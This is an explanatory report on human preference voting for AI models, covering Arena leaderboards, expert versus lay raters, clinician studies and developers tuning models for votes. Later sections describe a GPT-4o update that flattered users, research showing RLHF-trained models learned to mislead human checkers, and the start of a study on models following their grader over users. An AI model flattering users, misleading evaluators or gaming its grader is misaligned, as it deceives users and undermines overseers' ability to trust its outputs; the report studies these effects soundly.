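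The researchers then checked the facts in a random sample of 50 conversations. They found 12 responses that made factual claims, and 9 of these contained at least one error. Two of the errors concerned health: one response understated how often women in the United States die from pregnancy, and another attributed a recommended limit on sugar to the wrong source. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

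Two cases out of 50 conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but the difficulty of checking the claims helps explain why it does. The researchers allowed themselves up to 30 minutes per claim, and few people would spend that long checking a single number before casting an unpaid vote. Some of the false statistics the researchers found also appeared in reputable sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

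One user in the sample was an expert on Italian comics and kept asking questions until the model made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the correct replies propaganda. The simple model of voting doesn't account for users like the second, who notice the difference between two answers and reward the less accurate one. On politically charged subjects, more attention from voters might therefore improve accuracy less than the model predicts.

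### Auditing the votes

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the two examples it published, the winning answer misstated when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*.

In the other, the voter chose an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the voter could have caught the mistake with a calculator.

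Surge says 52% of the votes were wrong, but the figure is hard to interpret because the company did not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. In 2023 and 2024, Arena's voters chose a winner about 64% of the time. If Surge treated the four buttons as separate answers, two people pressing them at random in the usual proportions would disagree 73% of the time, so 52% would show a fair amount of agreement. If Surge counted only votes with a clear winner, random choices would produce 50% disagreement, and the voters would have done no better than chance.

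Surge also competes with free public votes, since it offers paid reviewers as the alternative. Its two examples prove that voters sometimes reward obvious errors, but two examples picked by a critic cannot show how common this is.

Search Arena's own check was smaller but better documented. Three expert annotators reviewed 100 sampled conversations and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the voters were not choosing at random.

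Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone judged carefully. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their task was different, as they were judging how chatbots use what they remember about a person, and they could also call two answers about equal. But if people agree with their own earlier choices only about two thirds of the time, experts are unlikely to agree with strangers much more often.

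### Whether voters are becoming more careful

Voters may notice more errors as they gain experience with AI. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. For a given pair, the share of voters who rejected both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, a large increase relative to the overall average of 17.1%. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared the same voters over time.

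Voters may have been reading more closely and finding more mistakes. They may also have come to expect more as better models appeared, and so rejected answers they would once have accepted. Chen and colleagues say that the votes are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Their other main result slightly suggests that voters were not noticing more errors. If they had been, the better model in each pair might have begun to win more often. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes with a clear winner did not change, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way over the whole period. However, the researchers defined the stronger model as the one with the higher rating from votes, and that rating could partly reflect style. More careful voting would hurt some of these models and help others, and the effects could cancel out.

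### How many votes depend on a hidden fact

None of this matters much for requests that don't depend on facts the user can't check, such as a request for a funny poem. The user also knows what they wanted, while an outside reviewer has to guess. For example, a reviewer might prefer the more thorough of two correct answers when the user only wanted something to paste into an email. Some of the disagreement between users and experts on Search Arena may therefore come from the experts' mistakes.

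*What Wins a Vote?* points out that preference leaderboards do not measure factual accuracy directly, and that Compar:IA describes its own ranking the same way.

Voters seem to reward correct answers when they can work out what is correct. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena. Three language models scored the answers on twelve qualities, and the researchers measured how much each quality helped to predict the votes. Correctness was the strongest predictor with two of the models' scores and the second strongest with the third's.

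Plausibility, which the researchers defined as sounding right regardless of truth, was also among the strongest predictors. When they scored a sample of answers by hand, completeness and plausibility both ranked ahead of correctness. A language model may also mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one, as a voter might, which would make votes look more closely tied to correctness than they are. The result still fits the idea that accuracy influences votes most where people can check it, because a reader can often redo a calculation without knowing the subject.

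It is hard to say how much of a leaderboard depends on facts that voters cannot judge. On Search Arena, only 19.3% of requests were factual lookups. The rest included requests for recommendations, explanations and creative writing. The main text leaderboard probably has an even smaller share of factual requests. In samples from the two sites, 61% of Search Arena prompts asked for current facts about real people, events or products, compared with 25% of ordinary text prompts.

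The 19.3% figure is too high in one sense, because a lookup is often the easiest kind of answer to check. A voter can confirm the date of a painting with a quick search. But the figure is also too low, because many other requests depend on facts. A language model classified 41% of a sample of Search Arena prompts as requests for exact details such as names, dates or numbers. The researchers' example of a recommendation is a request for the best laptop for machine learning under $1,500. The choice is partly a matter of taste, but the advice is useless if the price is wrong.

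## Where expert and lay raters disagree

Whether accuracy is a credence attribute depends on who reads the answer. A housing lawyer may see which of two answers about rent increases is wrong, while a tenant can't tell. Expert and lay votes should therefore differ most on questions where experts can spot errors that laypeople miss.

In the example with two kinds of voter, the more attractive but less accurate model won 55.6% of the votes at a checking rate of 0.1. Among experts with a checking rate of 0.7, it would win only 29.7%. When the differences between two models are small, the gap between the expert and lay vote shares is roughly

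$$\tfrac{1}{4}(r_E - r_L)\,a$$

where $r_E$ and $r_L$ are the checking rates of experts and laypeople and $a$ is the difference in accuracy. The gap is close to zero if the answers are equally accurate, if laypeople can check as well as experts (as with a simple sum), or if experts can't check either (as with a forecast of next year's interest rates). So agreement between experts and laypeople does not prove that the laypeople are judging well.

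The best way to test whether experts and lay raters disagree is to show both groups the same pairs of answers, but few studies do this. A leaderboard for professionals has different questions as well as different voters, because professionals ask about different things. Arena's Expert leaderboard uses different questions, but its voters still come from the general public.

### Expert questions from ordinary voters

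Arena added the Expert leaderboard in November 2025. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the language model DeepSeek V3 reads each prompt without the answers and judges whether it reflects an expert's way of thinking. It tags about 5.5% of prompts as expert, and the leaderboard counts the votes on those prompts.

Nobody checks the voters' qualifications. Arena's original post says that the company did not hire human experts and expects the tags to be noisy, although its help page has since described the prompts as the work of "expert contributors", which makes them sound like recruited specialists. One of the post's examples of an expert prompt asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its role in proving that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might ask that, but so might a student who could not check the answer.

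LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models' scores on expert and general prompts, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440, which raises Opus's chance of beating Grok from 49% to 65%.

This could happen because people who ask expert questions check the answers more carefully, or because Opus is much better than Grok at hard questions. The scores can't separate the two explanations. Models that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others had a median loss of 9. That suggests question difficulty matters, since extra reasoning should help most on hard problems. But Opus 4.5 gained more without this reasoning (85 points) than with it (52), so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

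Expert prompts also spread the scores out. The top 30 models spanned 84 points on them, compared with an average of 56 in random samples of the same size from all prompts. A wider spread makes models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the order is more accurate. LMArena compared the order with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks that relies on expert annotators. The five models that appear in both are in the same order, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 swap places. This is encouraging evidence that the order is accurate, but it covers very few models.

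### The same answers, judged by experts and by the crowd

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, compares expert and lay raters directly. Two experts gave their own preferences on battles in which GPT-4 Turbo had faced one of two weaker models. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd and first expert | Crowd and second expert | The two experts |
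|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The paper attributes the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That fits the theory, but the gap is clear only in the battles against Llama. In the battles against GPT-3.5, the crowd agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did, and the crowd's average agreement with the experts (78%) was almost as high as the experts' agreement with each other (79%).

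The comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two other models are the best evidence that lay votes can be nearly as good as expert ones, but these comparisons were easy to judge. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than either opponent, and people agree more readily when one answer is clearly better. On Search Arena, where the models were more evenly matched, experts agreed with voters 68% of the time.

In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, judges with master's degrees penalised the errors much more than crowd workers did, probably because they read more carefully. The questions needed no special expertise, so knowledge may not be the main difference between experts and crowds.

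*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found a gap between expert and lay raters in judging emotional support, even though the task involved no hidden facts. The study used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models answered the same 21 questions about the replies, such as whether the helper had validated the other person's emotions.

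The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowd workers were less reliable than either. Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67), but the crowd workers showed this pattern only weakly (0.17).

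Everything these raters needed was on the screen. Experts knew better what to look for, such as a question that invites the other person to say more. Their agreement on this was high, at 0.69. People wrote the supportive replies, and the raters used scales instead of choosing between two answers, so the result may not carry over to votes on chatbots. Still, it shows that a gap between experts and laypeople does not by itself measure hidden inaccuracy. Some of the gap comes from training in what counts as a good answer, and some from carelessness.

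### Votes by profession

Scale AI knows the occupations of its Showdown voters because they have given the company their résumés. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the job titles into 12 groups and analysed 108,176 battles. Adding profession to the regression significantly improved its predictions, even after they controlled for the topic of the prompt.

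With so many votes, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The post gives no single figure for the size of the effect, but the test it reports allows a rough estimate. If a profession's preferences typically differ from the average by $\delta$ in log odds, then $n$ votes add about $n\delta^2/4$ to the test statistic. After controlling for topic, the statistic was 305, and chance alone would produce about 209. The excess of 96 implies that $\delta$ is about 0.06, or 10 points on Arena's scale. This estimate assumes that the test included all the battles. It is also an average over professions and models, so some differences will be much larger.

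One of the larger disagreements is over code. In 32,535 coding battles, software engineers rated all four versions of the Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher than other users did. Engineers may see faults that don't show up when a program first runs, such as poor security or code that will be hard to change later. But the two groups judged different answers. Engineers ask more often about servers and security, while other users ask more about spreadsheets and AI itself. Controlling for a broad topic such as software doesn't remove that difference.

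The most useful data for a general leaderboard may be on who writes the prompts. Software and data professionals wrote 30.4% of the prompts about technology, while health professionals wrote 11.0% of those about health and legal professionals wrote 3.7% of those about law. Suppose experts check answers 70% of the time and everyone else 10%, whatever the subject. The average checking rate would be 0.28 for technology, 0.17 for health and 0.12 for law. In the example with two kinds of voter, the less accurate model loses its lead at a rate of 0.23, so it would lose on technology and win on health and law. The two checking rates are invented, but the expert shares are real, and they are lowest in health and law, two textbook fields for credence goods.

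### Clinicians as voters

One apparent solution to this problem is to let only experts vote, as *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does for medicine. It works much like Arena, but it accepts only clinicians and checks the licences of those in the United States. By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 general-purpose models, using their own questions.

Voters explained their choice in an optional text box for 153 votes. About a third of these explanations praised depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and around a tenth mentioned references or current guidelines. Some clinicians had clearly checked the answers. One rejected an answer because it described the wrong kind of structure in an image of brain tissue, and another noticed that a reference did not exist.

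The low share for accuracy does not mean that clinicians cared little about it. When both answers were correct, as may have been common for routine questions, they had to choose on other grounds. The explanations also cover only the tenth of votes that clinicians chose to explain, and a language model sorted them into categories. A clinician who wrote that one answer "breaks down the causes better" might have been praising the medical content or the layout.

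Clinicians did respond to layout. Wu and colleagues used nearly the same regression as Arena and found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 88% higher odds of winning, compared with 2% for ordinary voters in Arena's 2024 estimate. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the clinicians' figure has a very wide margin of error (35% to 174%) and lists had a negative association that partly cancels it. An answer with one standard deviation more of both bold text and lists had 26% higher odds. Length and citations had no clear effect in the regression. Controlling for style hardly changed the ranking of models, which correlated with the original at 0.96.

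The speed of the votes is another reason to doubt that every clinician checked the answers. The median vote took 55 seconds. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, so a typical pair was about 1,300 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading both would take more than five minutes, and only about one vote in ten took that long. Clinicians can skim familiar material and may have started reading while the models were still writing. Even so, many probably voted without reading every sentence, and could have missed a serious error, such as a wrong dose, that appeared in only one.

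Experts and laypeople may also have agreed more than the theory predicts. GPT-4o was among the top three models on *MedArena*, and LMArena reports that it also scored highly in the medicine category of the public leaderboard. The two sites tested different sets of models, so this is only weak evidence. But GPT-4o was one of the models that lost the most points on Arena's expert prompts, 29 to 39 depending on the version, so votes on expert-sounding questions are evidently not a good substitute for experts' votes.

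### Preferred answers that clinicians rated as harmful

Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could prefer an answer that is persuasive but wrong, and their site has no way to detect this. To address this, a group at the Swiss university EPFL asked clinicians for ratings as well as votes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 votes by 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. They found that models clinicians often preferred could still have high rates of inaccurate or harmful answers.

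*Preferred, Not Safer*, a longer version from August 2026, has 26,804 votes. Clinicians rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, and the researchers counted any negative score as a failure. The table shows the seven models that did not have to interpret heart tracings, a task almost every model failed.

| Model | Preference score | Failures on harmlessness | Failures on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
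| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |

The most preferred model had the highest failure rate on both criteria. The two zeros at the bottom come with very wide margins of error on the models' average accuracy ratings, so they probably rest on few ratings. Across all twelve models in the paper's results, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, or practically nothing. (A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which its table does not reproduce.)

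The models did not all answer the same questions, though, because each specialty chose which models to test. A model given harder cases would fail more often even if it were no worse than the others. Elhassan and colleagues therefore warn against using the figures to rank how dangerous the models are.

Their analysis of single votes avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same question. In about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also rated both answers.

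| Rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the other answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Worse | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Clinicians hardly ever voted for an answer they considered less accurate or more harmful, which is a much more reassuring result than the paper's title suggests. When they rated one answer as more accurate, they voted for it 97% of the time, and when they rated one as less harmful, they voted for it 93% of the time. The researchers stress that 46% of votes carried no positive signal about harm and 39% carried none about accuracy, but most of these were ties.

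These percentages, however, don't measure how often clinicians check the answers. The ratings record only the errors that the clinician noticed. If a cardiologist overlooks an outdated dose, neither the vote nor the accuracy rating will reflect it, and the two will still agree. A clinician who already likes an answer may also rate it generously on every criterion. The study shows that experts vote according to their beliefs about accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often those beliefs are correct.

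A vote also doesn't measure whether the winner is good enough. Clinicians rated 89.9% of the answers about heart tracings as inaccurate or harmful, but when two models both misread a tracing, one of them still gets the vote. This limitation would remain even if voters were perfectly careful, and it explains how a model can win often while many of its answers are wrong.

Ratings of length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. The regression fit was 0.588 for the first group, 0.551 for the second and 0.731 for all the measures together. The first two scores add up to far more than the third, so the groups overlap heavily, and clear, complete answers also tended to be rated as accurate. Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features, but that seems wrong for completeness, since an answer that leaves out a dangerous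 drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe.

Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to get better accuracy ratings, with a correlation of 0.62, but among longer answers the correlation was only 0.01. Longer answers may take more effort to check, which could explain the difference, but they also failed about twice as often, perhaps because they dealt with harder cases.

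The researchers suggest reversing any vote that contradicts the clinician's own ratings before computing the ranking. This would fix a small share of votes, but it can't correct for errors the clinician never noticed. Expertise seems to make raters check answers more often, at least where experts and crowds have judged the same answers, but the short voting times and the effect of bold text on *MedArena* suggest that experts still often don't check.

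### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Experts also disagree with each other, and one such disagreement became public in 2026. OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical literature and cites its sources. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (December 2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues questioned whether such specialised tools deserve their reputation. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026.

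The published study compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, OpenEvidence answered 89.6% of medical licensing questions correctly, and Gemini answered 97.4% correctly. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, OpenEvidence scored 62.6%, while the three general models scored between 77% and 88%.

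OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, and Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* sets out its technical objections. The company argued that the general models had been trained on the questions and answers. It also said that HealthBench, which OpenAI created, rewards arbitrary matters of style, and that its product lost 20% in one example for not using a particular email header. The objection about training data is reasonable, but it is less convincing because OpenEvidence had advertised its own perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.

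The *Peer Review File* shows that one of the journal's reviewers had raised similar doubts, finding fundamental flaws in the first version while accepting that its main observation might be right. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that three physicians from a panel of twelve rated each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again scored higher.

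Using new questions largely removes the objection that the models had memorised the test. UpToDate's makers replied that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the result because the researchers had published only some of the questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT who was not involved, told Spichak that such overall rankings favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational. If she is right, the physicians were partly rewarding style, as lay voters do.

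OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

A second group of physicians reached the opposite verdict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25% of its comparisons. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins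 by 21%.

None of these researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. Questions from its own users probably suit its product. On questions from HealthBench, its lead in accuracy shrank to 14%. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those without one.

Two details suggest that these specialists also relied on visible traits. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 39%, on the quality of its sources, even though the physicians saw the answers with the citations removed. They could judge by the trials and guidelines named in the text, but they couldn't check whether a citation supported the claim. Every system, including GPT-5.5, also came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. Longer answers may have been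 more accurate, or the physicians may have mistaken detail for accuracy.

Physicians judging the same pair of answers agreed between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Much of that agreement could have come from chance, since weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and only 0.09 for how easy the answers were to verify.

The two studies used different questions, different criteria and different versions of two of the three general models, so both results could be correct. Neither explains why so many physicians choose OpenEvidence in their own work. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who uses it, told Spichak that he values its layout and references. References make an answer easier to check, which is a good reason to choose a tool even if its answers are no more accurate. A comparison that hides the references can't measure this benefit. If a hospital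 wants physicians to certify such tools, the result may depend on who picks the questions.

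## How developers respond to being ranked by votes

Developers can choose which version of a model to enter on Arena and can train it on answers that earlier voters liked, though they cannot choose the questions. If voters seldom check facts, the effort model predicts that developers will put most of this work into visible traits. The best-documented case is a model from Meta.

### Llama 4 Maverick

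Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on 5 April 2025. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company advertised an Arena score of 1,417, above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second and the downloadable version ranked 32nd a week after the launch.

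Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the same prompts to the released model and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare each pair of answers. Their score for a trait is the share of pairs in which the experimental answer showed more of it, minus the share in which the released answer did. In nearly every pair, the experimental answer was longer (a score of 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95).

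Voters had been rewarding some of the same traits. Findeis and colleagues applied their method to 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and found that winning answers tended to have more structured formatting (0.17), be longer (0.16), make more confident statements (0.10) and admit uncertainty less often (−0.05). Gemini also tended to rate them as more factually correct (0.11).

The comparison of the two Mavericks lists five traits as weaker in the experimental version's answers, and factual correctness is not among them. This is only weak evidence that the experimental version was no less accurate, because the judge was a language model.

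Style control dropped the experimental version only from second to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd place. Either Arena's counts of length and formatting didn't capture much of what voters liked, or the experimental version was also better in substance. Enthusiasm may explain part of the gap, since the experimental version also fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting.

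Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and changed its own rules. Meta said it had been experimenting. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality on services that had not finished setting up the model. That explanation does not account for the two versions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

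Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it had been relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. If so, polish takes little effort, as the effort model assumes. But the case is limited as evidence, because Meta tuned its leaderboard entry and released a different model to the public.

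### Private tests of many versions

Three weeks after the Maverick affair, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how much developers tested models on Arena before release. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles and found that developers could enter several unreleased versions under false names, see the scores privately, and publish only the model they chose. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025 and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic labs had none.

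Large developers also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it through its models' battles and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. A model from either company appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. Developers who ran their models on their own servers saw every prompt sent to those models, whereas those who used another company's servers could request only a fifth of the data on their models.

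Old prompts are useful because voters repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few battles. This gives them a motive to find unfairness, but that doesn't affect the counts.

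### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters one model under several names and publishes the highest score. All the entries are equally strong, but each score also contains some luck, because it depends on which voters and questions that entry happened to get. The highest score probably belongs to one of the luckier entries. If luck has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points and there are $N$ entries, the published score will exceed the true one by an average of

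$$c_N \, \sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

In April 2025 a Gemini model with 3,325 votes had a margin of error of about 11.5 points, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 6.

| Entries | $c_N$ | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 points |

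A gain of 12 points could change the order at the top of the table, where neighbouring models are often only a few points apart, but it would not turn a weak model into the leader.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, on the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A gap that large is ordinary luck, because with margins of error of about 21 points, more than a quarter of the time two identical models would differ by at least 17 points. The researchers' point is that a developer could publish the higher score.

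Real candidates differ in strength. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. If true strength also varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer of 27 will score about 42 points above the average candidate. About 38 of those points would remain if new voters judged it, and only 3 or 4 are luck.

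### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena objected mainly to the estimated size of the effect. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, although the body of the paper gives about 50 points for twenty. Both figures come from a simulation. By the formula above, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first figure and 27 to produce the second. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's team, points out that the result depends entirely on the assumed spread.

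LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 13 in the table. It also says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, which hardly contradicts Singh and colleagues, whose figures for models with downloadable weights and for fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

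The technical note also argues that real differences between candidates are not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This answers the complaint about luck well, but it assumes that the model voters like best is the best model. Suppose candidates vary equally in style and accuracy, independently of each other, and one vote in ten comes from someone who checks accuracy. The winning candidate's expected gain in accuracy is only a tenth of its gain in style, and new votes won't correct this, because the new voters have the same tastes. On these assumptions, picking the winner by votes misses most of the opportunity to pick a more accurate model, though it does not make the model less accurate.

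Arena later changed several rules. On 18 September 2025 it began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed before the official release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. These rules address both luck and a repeat of the Maverick case.

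Developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the losers. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote giving the number of versions behind each top score. The policy requires none of these measures. It has also become vaguer about data: an older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, while the current one refers to "a fraction" of the data.

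### Training on Arena's data

Besides choosing among finished models, developers can chase votes by training on Arena conversations. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

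| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the figure is not reliable evidence of gains on Arena itself. That objection is fair. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on the two correlate at 98.6%, but that correlation is across models trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained on prompts like those in the test.

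This experiment comes close to testing the sixth prediction, that developers who compete for votes shift effort away from accuracy. The amount of training was fixed, so Arena examples replaced other data, such as mathematics or code. MMLU scores fell slightly, but the drop did not grow consistently with the share of Arena data: it was 2.1 points at 30% and 0.6 points at 70%. The exam has about 14,000 questions, so chance could easily produce the smaller drop, but probably not the larger one. Knowledge therefore stayed about level while the win rate rose sharply.

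It's unclear what the model learned from the Arena data. It may have learned to write long, well-formatted answers, which language-model judges tend to rate highly, or to handle the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it can't measure how often the model would make something up in a free-form reply.

### Approval as a training signal

Developers can train models on user approval without a public leaderboard. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

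OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Small trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway and later called that decision wrong.

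A thumbs-up is an even weaker check than an Arena vote because the user sees only one answer. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has no second opinion to compare it with. Still, OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of each, so it is unknown how much user ratings contributed to the problem. The error was also unusually easy to see, since users could post the absurd compliments online. A slightly wrong tax rule would not have led OpenAI to withdraw an update in three days.

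An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects people's ability to spot errors. This method trains a model towards answers that people are likely to approve. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Some answers concerned a long reading passage, and others were solutions to programming problems.

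The training made the models more convincing without improving their performance on the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

Wen and colleagues' result suggests that training on approval can lower the checking rate, even if voters are as careful as before. The experiment used models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But its time limit was generous compared with a leaderboard, where many people vote within a minute.

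### Models that side with their grader

Much current training replaces human approval with an automatic grader, such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The grader's criteria can then conflict with what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two a model follows. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training.

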